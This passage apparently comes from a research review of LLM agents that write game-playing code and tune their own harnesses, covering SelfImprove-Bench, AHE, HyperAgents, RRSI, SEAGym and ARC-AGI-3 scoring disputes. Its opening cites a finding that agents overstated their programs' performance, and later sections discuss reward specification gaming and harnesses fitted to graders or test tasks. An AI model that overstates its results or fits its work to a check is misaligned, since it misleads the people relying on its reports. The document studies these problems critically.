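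Codex also wrote the experiment reports in Weng's appendix. These reports call for some caution because Huang and Xiao found agents overstating their programs' performance. Other people can check the main scores by running the published commands.

### Object lists and hand-written hints

A year earlier, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had obtained good scores from programs of this kind, with more human help and an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, they used the model to improve programs for three games over 20 rounds. The programs received a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so they did not have to find them in an image.

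| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

Development took 36 to 91 minutes per game, while the neural networks trained for 2 to 27 hours. The Breakout score is not directly comparable with Weng's because the evaluation games lasted only about 4,000 steps.

Part of the strategy came from the researchers, who divided each program into functions and described what each should do. For Breakout, the description included the values of the bricks and the advantage of opening a tunnel through the wall. The researchers also wrote feedback for different levels of performance. In Pong, the best program scored 7 when the model learned from short stretches of play, and 21 when the model also received this feedback and the score of a full game.

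As in Weng's Breakout program, the finished code mixes geometry with fitted numbers. Kuang and colleagues withheld the position of Breakout's right wall, but the model inferred it (x = 152) from where the ball turned round. That value will hold whenever the layout is the same. The Pong program also multiplies its tolerance for error by 0.7 near the edges of the screen and by 0.5 for some slow balls. These factors may be useful in general, or they may reflect only the few games the model saw.

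The researchers switched sticky actions off and report no test on altered games. Several of them also switched sticky actions off in a later study of eight Atari games, *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), because the code improved more steadily without the added randomness. Doing so is sensible for studying how a model revises code, but it removes one of the simplest checks on what the code has learned.

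### Tuning against a fixed pool of opponents

Weng calls the method *heuristic learning*, and a group at Tsinghua University has since tested it on less familiar games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 games from the university's annual programming contest and 1,920 programs by human contestants. A coding agent could play up to 128 practice matches against opponents of its choice and request up to 16 evaluations against all the human programs for that game. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, and none of the seven agents tested reached it in the other six.

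Each run's score is the best result among its evaluated versions, and the benchmark reports the median of three runs. The median avoids the selection in Weng's figure of 1.18, but taking the best version still introduces some selection within each run. Facing 44 to 323 opponents leaves less room for luck than playing one repeatable game. However, the same fixed opponents are used for both the feedback and the final ranking, so success against them may not carry over to new opponents, as with the StarCraft II programs.

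The published edits again include both broad ideas and adjusted numbers. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, an agent running the model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st to second place. One edit raised the penalty for sending several heroes to the same mine from 2,000 to 5,000, and the program moved from 29th to 18th. A later edit concentrated upgrades on two heroes and moved it from 14th to third. Two other ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and the agent then returned to its best version.

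### The best of eight submissions

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a harder version of the problem, in which their programs get only the screen as input and the game keeps running while they compute. The language model Qwen3.8-27B writes a program, submits it for up to 60 seconds of play, studies the recording and revises the code, with at most eight submissions per run. The test covers 170 tasks in 34 browser games, each scored by percentage progress towards its goal.

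The programs averaged 47.80%, compared with 30.90% for a small neural network that chose moves directly. But the programs' average uses the best submission from each run, with every submission starting from the task's prescribed initial configuration, whereas the neural network had one attempt of 180 seconds. Taking the best of four complete runs, each with eight submissions, raises the programs' figure to 65.21%.

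A run's best score doesn't show how reliably its program plays. In one run of the game Snake, the goal was to eat six apples, and the eight submissions ate 0, 0, 2, 1, 6, 6, 4 and 6. The run counts as a complete success because its best submission reached six. The average of about three apples would understate the result, because the early programs used a worse method. But the drop to four after two successes leaves it unclear how often the chosen program would reach six. Qiu and colleagues say that measuring a program's reliability would require running it again on fresh games.

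On 31 of the tasks, the programs scored 32.30% and direct play by the same language model scored 26.46%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.60 to 13.15 points. The programs' lead over the same model is therefore uncertain, even though they had the advantage of several attempts.

One program, for the number puzzle 2048, is 153 lines long. It identifies each tile by matching the colour of a small patch of the screen to a stored list, then moves up or left, whichever merges more tiles. This rule for choosing moves would work in any copy of 2048, but the stored colours and positions would fail if the board looked different or appeared elsewhere on the screen.

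*EvoPolicyGym* (2026) has a reporting rule that avoids most of these difficulties. The coding agent sees the results of its training games, and a server tests versions of its program on hidden validation games. The version that does best in validation then plays a third set of games, which determines the final score. A lucky validation result can still lead to the wrong choice of program, but it does not count towards the score.

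### Why training on Stack needed an audited reward

Qiu and colleagues also tried to improve the small neural network on a single game, Stack, by changing its weights. In Stack, a block slides back and forth above a tower and the player chooses when to drop it. The game cuts off whatever hangs over the edge, so the next block has less to land on. The goal is 30 layers, and a player who keeps 95% of the block on each drop ends with only about 21% of the original area.

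GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, built a simulator for the training and designed the reward. A drop that landed earned 0.2 + 0.8q⁴ points, where q is the fraction of the block that survived, and a failed drop earned a penalty. From each position the network produced eight replies, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

This rewarded some very bad drops. A drop that keeps only 0.89% of the block earns a reward of almost exactly 0.2, which is far above average when most of the other replies fail. An audit of all 1,024 replies found 115 drops that lost more than half the block but still counted as good. After the 0.89% drop, even a strong reference controller could build the tower no higher than two layers, but it could have finished the tower if the drop had come at a better moment.

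The audited reward is positive only if at least 90% of the block survives and the drop is nearly as good as the reference controller's. Training also uses this reward directly, without comparing it to the rest of the group. With both changes, all 115 bad drops count as bad.

Shah and colleagues' narrow definition of specification gaming requires incorrect feedback. The original reward met that condition, but there is little sign that the network learned to exploit it. In the simulator, the average height was 3.50 layers before this stage of training, 3.75 after training with the original reward and 4.00 after training with the audited one. In the real game, the audited version averaged 3.25 layers, up from 2.25. Only 76 of the audited version's 1,024 training replies were precise enough to earn a positive reward, so it had few good drops to learn from.

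The task was possible with the same images and delay, since a hand-written program that knew the simulator's colours and geometry completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulated games. Qwen3.8-27B's programs for the real game averaged about five layers, again counting the best submission from each run.

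## SelfImprove-Bench, a test of how far self-improvement carries over to other games

No one has yet published a test of Weng's Atari programs on altered games. SelfImprove-Bench, by Xu and colleagues, is such a test for agents in which a language model plays the game and only the harness changes. They call a gain *self-improvement* to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and games the agent never met while revising its harness, and *task fitting* to the extent that it is confined to the training instances.

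### Five levels of test

The agent plays a sequence of training games and may revise its harness after each new one. The benchmark then measures the gain at five levels:

- G0: the same instances again. During training, the agent sometimes replays an earlier instance. It may not revise its harness after a replay.
- G1: new instances of the training game at the same difficulty.
- G2: harder instances of the training game.
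- G3: a different game that relies mainly on the same ability.
- G4: a different game that relies mainly on another ability.

At G1 to G4, the fully revised agent and the original agent play the same instances. G0 compares the agent's replay of an instance with its first attempt at it. The agent may already have revised its harness many times before that first attempt, so G0 only measures what changed between the two attempts.

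The benchmark has six games, two for each of three abilities.

| Game | Main ability | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Planning | Writes a complete day-by-day plan for buying, planting, harvesting and selling crops |
| Combat | Planning | Builds a deck of cards and fights a chain of enemies, with shops in between and a boss at the end |
| Hero | Reasoning | Works out the hidden rules of a text adventure from demonstrations, then gives all its moves at once |
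| Sweepmine | Reasoning | Marks every mine on a partly hidden board, as in Minesweeper |
| MC | Exploration | Finds and collects resources in a browser version of Minecraft |
| Astray | Exploration | Steers a ball through a maze |

In Farm and Combat, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as a solution found by the researchers' search program. That program takes shortcuts to save time, so an agent can score more than 1. In the other four games, 1 means complete success.

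### What ACE, AHE and HyperAgents edit

ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, edits only a playbook of written advice that the model reads while it works.

AHE, described in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can change much more. It splits the harness into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, the tools themselves, middleware (code that manages the exchange between the model and its tools), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. AHE must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break, and the next round of results determines whether the edit stays. AHE cannot write to the scoring code or the model's settings, so it can't raise its score by switching off the scorer or choosing a better model.

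In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code, into a single program. The meta agent can change any part of that program, including itself. The system, HyperAgents, keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. In their main experiments, they kept the language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing an earlier version fixed.

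HyperAgents hardly used this extra freedom in SelfImprove-Bench, and none of the changes in its final versions were to the meta agent. In a separate experiment on Combat, Xu and colleagues applied the same method to DeepSeek Harness, an existing general-purpose agent, and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. The resulting agent scored 1.326 on medium instances, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed and 0.751 for the original agent. Self-editing may therefore help, but this is one comparison on one game.

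### Gains on new instances, harder ones and other games

Three methods and six games make 18 pairs. Of these, 16 improved on new instances at the training difficulty, 14 on harder instances, and only nine on another game of the same kind. The revised agents also outscored Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness on medium instances of every game except MC, where Claude Code did best.

Scores unexpectedly fell on replayed instances in eight of the 18 pairs. An agent that had memorised its training games should do best on those instances, but AHE on MC and ACE on Sweepmine improved on new instances and got worse on replayed ones. The declines could be noise, or a later edit could have damaged something that used to work.

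The table gives two contrasting results in full. The HCI columns show the *Headroom-Closed Index*, the share of the gap between the starting score and a reference score that the agent closed.

| Test | HyperAgents trained on Combat | HCI | AHE trained on MC | HCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0, replayed instances | 0.881 → 1.226 | 62.5% | 0.903 → 0.728 | −179.4% |
| G1, new instances | 0.597 → 1.433 | 100.0% | 0.505 → 0.720 | 43.4% |
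| G2, harder instances | 0.233 → 1.314 | 100.0% | 1.000 → 0.600 | none |
| G3, other game of the same kind | 1.048 → 1.191 (Farm) | 109.2% | 0.400 → 0.400 (Astray) | 0.0% |

HyperAgents improved at every level after training on Combat. The Combat-trained version did slightly better on Farm than the version trained on Farm, which scored 1.179. Training AHE on MC helped only on new medium instances.

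The ranking of the methods also changes between difficulty levels. After training on Farm, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE on medium instances (1.179 to 1.080) but lower on hard ones (0.942 to 1.069). AHE's lead on hard instances came from its starting harness, which scored 1.073 before training. AHE's score then fell slightly, while HyperAgents' rose from 0.857.

The direction of transfer can matter too. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after training on Hero, but worse on Hero after training on Sweepmine. This may be because Sweepmine shows the updated board after every move, while Hero requires the whole sequence of moves at once. A habit of checking the board after each move would not help in Hero.

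Xu and colleagues tested transfer to another kind of game only for HyperAgents, and five of the eight pairings had a positive index. Training on either Farm or Combat led to a better Hero score than training on Hero. This is weak evidence of transfer, because training on Hero had lowered the score from 0.100 with no training to 0.085. Training on Farm also led to a better Sweepmine score than training on Sweepmine. This is stronger evidence, because training on Sweepmine had raised the score from 0.086 to 0.205.

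### The Headroom-Closed Index, worked by hand

The index is

HCI = (s_a − s_b) / (s_r − s_b),

where s_b is the average score before training, s_a the average afterwards and s_r the reference score. On medium Combat, ACE went from 0.533 to 0.592, and the published index is 6.6%. Xu and colleagues do not state the reference scores, but they can be recovered from the published figures: s_r = 0.533 + 0.059/0.066, or about 1.43. This matches HyperAgents' final score on those instances, 1.433, and using that score gives

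(0.592 − 0.533) / (1.433 − 0.533) = 0.059 / 0.900 = 6.6%.

The same reference score also gives AHE's 99.2%. On hard Combat and medium Farm, the reference is again HyperAgents' final score, the highest of the three trained agents' scores. On hard Farm, it works out at about 1.30, well above all three agents' scores, and its source is unclear. In the other four games, it is 1, the score for complete success.

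HyperAgents' 100% on Combat therefore follows from the choice of reference. It means that no other trained agent did better, but it doesn't show how much better a player could do. In Hero, AHE was also the best of the three, rising from 0.097 to 0.526, but its index is only 47.5% because the reference there is 1. With the kind of reference used for Combat, AHE's index would also be 100%.

The index makes small changes look large when the starting score is near the reference. AHE's score on medium Farm fell by only 0.025, about 2%, but its index is −33.8% because it started just 0.074 below the reference. On hard MC, AHE started at 1.000, so calculating the index would require dividing by zero. ACE gained 0.148 on medium Farm and 0.059 on medium Combat, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, but its indexes are 81.3% and 6.6%, a ratio of 12 to 1. The raw scores are better for comparing results between games.

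### Training on one fixed instance

The most direct test of fixed training games compares four training schedules for HyperAgents. One schedule repeats a single medium-difficulty instance. The other three vary the instances, with difficulty that stays medium, is mixed or increases. After each schedule, the agent is tested on instances it has not seen. The first row gives the scores before any training, taken from the main experiment.

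| Training schedule | Combat, medium | Combat, hard | Hero, medium | Hero, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| One fixed medium instance | 0.772 | 0.507 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| Increasing difficulty | 1.332 | 1.080 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Mixed difficulty | 1.388 | 1.195 | 0.145 | 0.037 |
| Random medium instances | 1.433 | 1.314 | 0.085 | 0.082 |

On Combat, training on a single instance produced about a fifth of the gain from random instances in the medium test and about a quarter in the hard test, so the agent learned something general even from one instance. All three varied schedules scored at least 1.332 on medium Combat, so the fixed instance's low score is probably not just due to an unlucky run.

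The published scores do not show why the agent learned less. It may have overfitted its harness to that one chain of fights, as the CoinRun networks trained on few levels overfitted to those levels. It may also have solved the instance early and had nothing left to learn from it. Its score on the fixed instance would help show whether it overfitted, but the comparison covers only unseen instances.

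On medium Hero, the score was slightly higher after training on a fixed instance than on random ones, 0.100 to 0.085. But the score without training was also 0.100, so training on the fixed instance made no improvement. Each Hero task's score is the average of five episodes. With ten test tasks, for example, one more perfectly solved episode would add 0.02, more than the difference between the two schedules.

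Training on harder games did not improve scores on hard tests. In both games, training on random medium-difficulty instances gave the best hard-test scores, although training on mixed and increasing difficulty did better on medium-difficulty Hero tests.

### How much the differences can bear

Xu and colleagues report no error bars, and each result seems to come from one training run. A second run with the same settings could produce a different harness, so testing one finished harness on more instances would not measure all of the uncertainty.

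The scores are least reliable for MC and Astray, where the evaluation uses only five fixed tasks per game. AHE's drop from 1.000 to 0.600 on hard MC could come from failing two of the five tasks. Before training, AHE scored 0.505 on the medium MC tasks and 1.000 on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels poorly reflect how hard those tasks were for this agent.

Another weakness is that some test instances may not be new. The benchmark rejects a training instance if its description matches that of a test instance, but the description includes the seed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two different descriptions may therefore produce the same game.

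How much this matters depends on the game. A Sweepmine board at difficulty 3 has 49 squares and eight mines, which allows about 451 million layouts, so an accidental repeat is very unlikely. Farm varies far less, because the difficulty fixes the starting cash, the land and the number of days, and the seed only chooses which crops are available. At difficulty 5 the generator chooses 12 crops, so the catalogue must contain at least 12. If it contained exactly 12, there would be 495 possible farms at difficulty 3, where the generator chooses eight crops, and only one at difficulty 5. Comparing the crops in each farm would show any overlap, even without the seeds.

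### Why edits written for one game can help in another

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to split the three methods' final edits into 915 separate proposals and label each one. Most were specific to the training game, and only 14.2% of ACE's proposals, 7.8% of AHE's and 36.5% of HyperAgents' applied more widely. Yet half of the transfers to another game of the same kind improved performance.

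An edit that helps in only one game can still work on new instances of that game. In Combat, the agent can see the exact cards it will draw and the enemy's repeating pattern of attacks, so a program can compare complete plans. AHE and HyperAgents both wrote solvers that look for a win with as much health left as possible, while ACE could only advise the agent to compare plans by remaining health. The final scores on medium instances were 1.427 for AHE, 1.433 for HyperAgents and 0.592 for ACE. The solvers are useless in Farm, but they work on fights the agent has never seen, including harder ones.

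A few general edits may be enough to improve scores in other games, since one useful change can matter more than fifty irrelevant ones. Repairs to how an agent calls tools, formats answers or recovers from errors are likely candidates. Such repairs made up 68% of AHE's final proposals for Farm, and the version tuned on Farm raised AHE's Combat score from 0.674 to 0.792. A model may also apply advice written for one game to others. For example, "Recheck all the constraints after each move" makes sense in games other than Sweepmine.

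However, the share of general edits is a poor predictor of transfer. About two thirds of ACE's proposals for Hero were general and its Sweepmine score rose by 0.100, while only 9% of AHE's were general and its score rose by 0.168. The labels are also uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with the model's judgement of scope in 88% of a sample of 100, but they could see its labels. Removing the general edits and repeating the transfer tests would be more informative than counting them.

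### Regularised self-improvement

Other studies of harness tuning have found much clearer fitting to the training tasks, mostly outside games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned harnesses on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best harness on ten more, and found no significant gain on another 34. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an agent that answers questions from documents used the same 20 examples to propose and check its edits. Its score on those examples rose by 24.44 points, but its score on 100 test examples did not rise as much.

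Lin and colleagues are more optimistic about AHE and argue that its edits capture general engineering experience. AHE raised its score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench from 69.7% to 77.0%, but it had used all 89 tasks for tuning. When the researchers ran the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, the success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more bugs fixed. The harness also raised the scores of three other language model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks. These results show that the harness isn't tied to one model, but they are weak evidence that it helps with unfamiliar work.

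Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to prevent task fitting by restricting how the loop learns from its training scores. RRSI stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. The agent may still edit any part of its harness, but each round works under these rules:

1. A candidate may combine only a limited number of separate edits. The limit falls during the run from b_max to b_min, following b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T)), where t is the current round and T the total. If the limits were five and one, for example, a candidate could combine five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. With fewer edits per candidate, it is easier to tell which of them helped.
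2. The agent sees a record of earlier candidates, including failures, so that it doesn't keep testing the same idea on the same tasks.
3. Before any scoring, a critic reads the candidate's code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the training benchmark.
4. The candidate's score may not fall more than δ below the best score so far. The researchers estimate δ in advance by running the unchanged harness repeatedly and measuring how much its score varies.
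5. If a candidate improves on the current harness by more than δ, it may use more computing only in proportion to its gain: ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS, where ΔC is the relative increase in cost and ΔS the gain in score. A separate rule covers smaller changes.
6. The loop marks parts of the harness for deletion if they have brought no measured gain for several rounds.

The fourth rule is looser than the Ladder, which accepts a new record only if it beats the old one by a set margin. RRSI's floor stops small losses from adding up, but it does not by itself prevent a candidate from being selected because it scored well by chance.

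Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods. Each method tuned a harness on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested each harness on 40 other legal tasks and on three unfamiliar benchmarks of office work. The last column shows the average across those three benchmarks.

| Method | Training tasks | New legal tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
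| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained least on the training tasks and most on the unfamiliar benchmarks. AHE and TTHE ended up scoring lower than the harness they started from. All the methods did about equally well on new legal tasks, so a conventional held-out set would not have shown the difference between them. The new legal tasks correspond roughly to G1 in SelfImprove-Bench, while the unfamiliar benchmarks are closer to G3 or G4.

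Removing only the rules about proposing edits lowered the average on unfamiliar benchmarks to 41.9, and removing only the rules about accepting them lowered it to 41.0, so both groups of rules seem to contribute. The harness used 3.80 million tokens per task without any of the rules, 2.42 million with them, and 1.56 million at the start. The published tables give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

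A language model graded most of the legal and office tasks, so a harness might have raised its scores by learning to write what the grader scores highly. That explanation is less likely because RRSI also improved by 4.3 points on an unfamiliar set of engineering problems that simulators grade.

Nobody seems to have tested RRSI on the games discussed here. Its critic would probably reject a list of moves for a particular maze. It would have more trouble catching a number such as the 1,024-step wait in Weng's Breakout program, which contains no explicit reference to the training games even if it was fitted to them. Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the edits and acted as the critic, so it may miss the same problems in both roles.

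### Other restraints on harness edits

Several other methods screen edits in a similar way. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate agent to look for leaked answers and limits how many worked examples an edit may add, then uses validation tasks to choose the final version. *HarnessCompass* (2026) rejects edits that mention a particular task or contain code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks.

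Such a screen has to distinguish edits specific to a game from edits specific to one instance of it. The Combat solvers were the most useful edits in the benchmark, and they were specific to that game. A screen that rejected everything specific to Combat would remove them, while one that rejected only references to particular fights would keep them. The right screen depends on whether the designers want a good Combat player or an agent that is good at games in general.

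Another approach is to change the training. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of the agent's written instructions while the agent works on a training task. The method adapts dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so that each edit has to work for all of them.

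### SEAGym's measurements during training

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests harnesses repeatedly during tuning as well as at the end. Its 80 training tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from the maths and physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It uses 35 other tasks for validation, 55 new tasks from the same sources for testing, and 80 exam questions from other subjects to test transfer. The table shows success rates for the starting harness and for the version with the best validation score. TF-GRPO is a method that learns by comparing several attempts at the same task.

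| Method | Validation | New tasks, same sources | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 40.0% → 57.1% | 40.0% → 49.1% | 22.5% → 28.8% |
| ACE | 37.1% → 40.0% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 22.5% → 25.0% |
| TF-GRPO | 31.4% → 48.6% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 26.3% → 23.8% |

AHE and TF-GRPO both gained 17.1 points on validation, but AHE kept about half of that gain on new tasks and TF-GRPO kept about a fifth. Part of each drop is due to selection bias, because the tested versions were chosen by their validation scores.

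Zheng and colleagues started AHE four times with different batch sizes, and before any edits its success rate on the 55 new tasks ranged from 38.2% to 41.8%, which gives some idea of the noise. ACE's gain of 3.6 points, or two tasks, is no larger than that range. AHE's gain of 9.1 points is larger, but it depended on the batch size. AHE improved with 20 tasks per batch, hardly changed with 40, and finished below its starting score with 10 (by 14.5 points) and 80 (by 16.4 points).

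Scores on familiar tasks fell at G0 in SelfImprove-Bench, and repeated tests of AHE on its 80 training tasks suggest one way this can happen. AHE solved 34 tasks at the start and 43 at the end, but only 6 after the fourth of five passes, because an edit had broken the code that assembles messages for the model. The next pass repaired it. A single software fault can therefore lower scores on familiar tasks even if the harness still contains everything the agent had learned.

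Recovery may depend on the variety of training tasks. When AHE trained only on exam questions, its third version solved 47.3% of the new tasks, but its final version solved no new, validation or other-subject tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the terminal tasks helped the mixed run recover because they expose faults in tools and code that exam questions do not.

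## ARC-AGI-3, where the scored games are hidden

Once researchers publish the games they held back from one agent, the next agent may have practised on them. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026, avoids this by keeping 110 of its games secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, publishes the other 25 to show what the games are like.

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing happens between moves, so reflexes don't matter. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels that build on the ones before.

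### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC Prize scores agents by how few actions they need compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. If the median tester who completed a level took h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median tester to complete a level scores 25% for it. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times as many, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, because neither changes the game.

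Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as a human on each, scores 25% on each of them and (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10% for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

These percentages depend on the choice of human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original rule in March used the second-best tester. If that tester took 10 actions and the median tester took 14, an agent that took 20 would score 25% under the original rule and 49% under the current one. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. The average person would score much less than 100%.

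### Why the public games cannot stand in for the hidden ones

Of the 110 hidden games, 55 are *semi-private*. ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. The other 55 are *fully private* and decide the annual competition.

ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier than the hidden ones, and few of the hidden games' rules appear in the public set. Its designers also checked that the games were distinct by comparing programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Code that an agent has stored for one game should therefore help little in another.

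ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, much like the route-storing program in the maze example. ARC Prize therefore never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard, though they do appear on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results.

One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has scores on both kinds of game with the official set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives 13.3% on the public games and an official score of 7.8% on the semi-private games. The 5.5-point difference could be a generalisation gap, but harder semi-private games may account for all of it. Scoring against human players only partly corrects for difficulty, because a level the agent fails to complete scores zero however many actions people needed.

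Keeping a test secret does not always prevent developers from training for it. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier collections of grid puzzles, the secret puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta, which are the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The model evidently knew the format, but this doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

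ARC Prize calls this *domain-specific overfitting*, meaning preparation for a benchmark's general style of task. *Task-specific overfitting* is preparation by someone who knows the actual games used in the test. Keeping the scored games secret prevents task-specific overfitting as long as they don't leak. Secrecy only limits domain-specific overfitting, so ARC Prize also made the secret games unlike the public ones.

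### The Duke harness

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, called ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University (Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra) built one that lets the model run Python code over the record of its earlier moves and screens. A model can't keep many 64 × 64 grids in view at once, and with code it can pick out the parts it needs. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. It published these results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

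| Game | Used to build the harness? | Without the harness | With the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ls20, ft09, vc33 | Yes | Not given | Solved, with about as many actions as people |
| A variant of TR87 | No | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a harness's success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder likewise describes the 97.1% as a score on a known game and the 0% as a score on an unfamiliar one. But the Duke team used neither game to build its harness, so the TR87 result is a success on a held-out game. The gain was large, since the same model scored nothing on TR87 without the harness.

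The two figures show that the harness helped on one unfamiliar game and not on another. They are not enough to calculate a generalisation gap, which would compare the average score on the three games used to build the harness with the average on the other 22. The harness may have failed on BP35 because it was fitted too closely to other kinds of game, or because BP35 was too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. ARC Prize describes the results across the public set as extremely bimodal, but the paper gives scores for only these two games.

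ARC Prize also concluded from the experiment that problems with reading the grid or formatting moves don't explain the model's score of zero without a harness. This conclusion is better supported than the other, because a model that scores 97.1% on a game with a harness can evidently do both.

### The 2025 preview contest

An earlier contest used the same three public games and three private ones. It ran for 30 days in July and August 2025. Developers could train and test their agents on the public games, and ARC Prize ranked them on the private games. It received 12 entries and tested eight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven of them:

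| Agent | Method | Private score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that predicts which actions change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of the screens reached so far | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of the screens reached so far | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves guided by rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |
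| Fluxonian | Language model with a small purpose-built programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

The contest was designed to reward generalisation, but it didn't measure how much each agent's score dropped on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize links to replays of the entrants playing the public games but doesn't give their scores on those games. The Duke harness and another from the company Symbolica AI solved all three public games, but comparing them with the contest winner, which scored 12.58% on the private games, wouldn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar games, because the agents differ too.

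The ranking also depends on whether agents are compared by levels completed or by score. The prizes went to the agents that completed the most levels, so Blind Squirrel came second with 13. Fluxonian completed five but had a higher score than Blind Squirrel because it used far fewer actions. With three private games, a single game can change an agent's score by up to 33 points.

The two prize-winners searched more cleverly than a random player but still relied on trying many actions. On the public game vc33, StochasticGoose clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned where clicking had an effect. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the full benchmark, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with an exception for the easy first level. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first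 level of ls20.

### The dispute over memory between moves

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles games that nobody prepared it for. A harness written for ARC-AGI-3 contains its designers' ideas about the games, so they deserve some of the credit for a high score. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. In this report's terms, that setup is a minimal harness because it determines what the model can remember from one move to the next, although ARC Prize calls it testing without a harness.

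OpenAI objected to those decisions in July 2026. Its models are trained to reason in private before they act, and in OpenAI's own products they can look back at that reasoning. The official set-up discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again before every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the model could see at most its last 42 screens.

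OpenAI reran the public games with two settings on. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

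The result is good evidence that the official set-up had lowered Sol's score on the public games. OpenAI looked at failed games before choosing the two settings, but selection bias is very unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points. Both settings were already in use in ChatGPT and Codex, and two on-off choices allow little tuning to 25 games.

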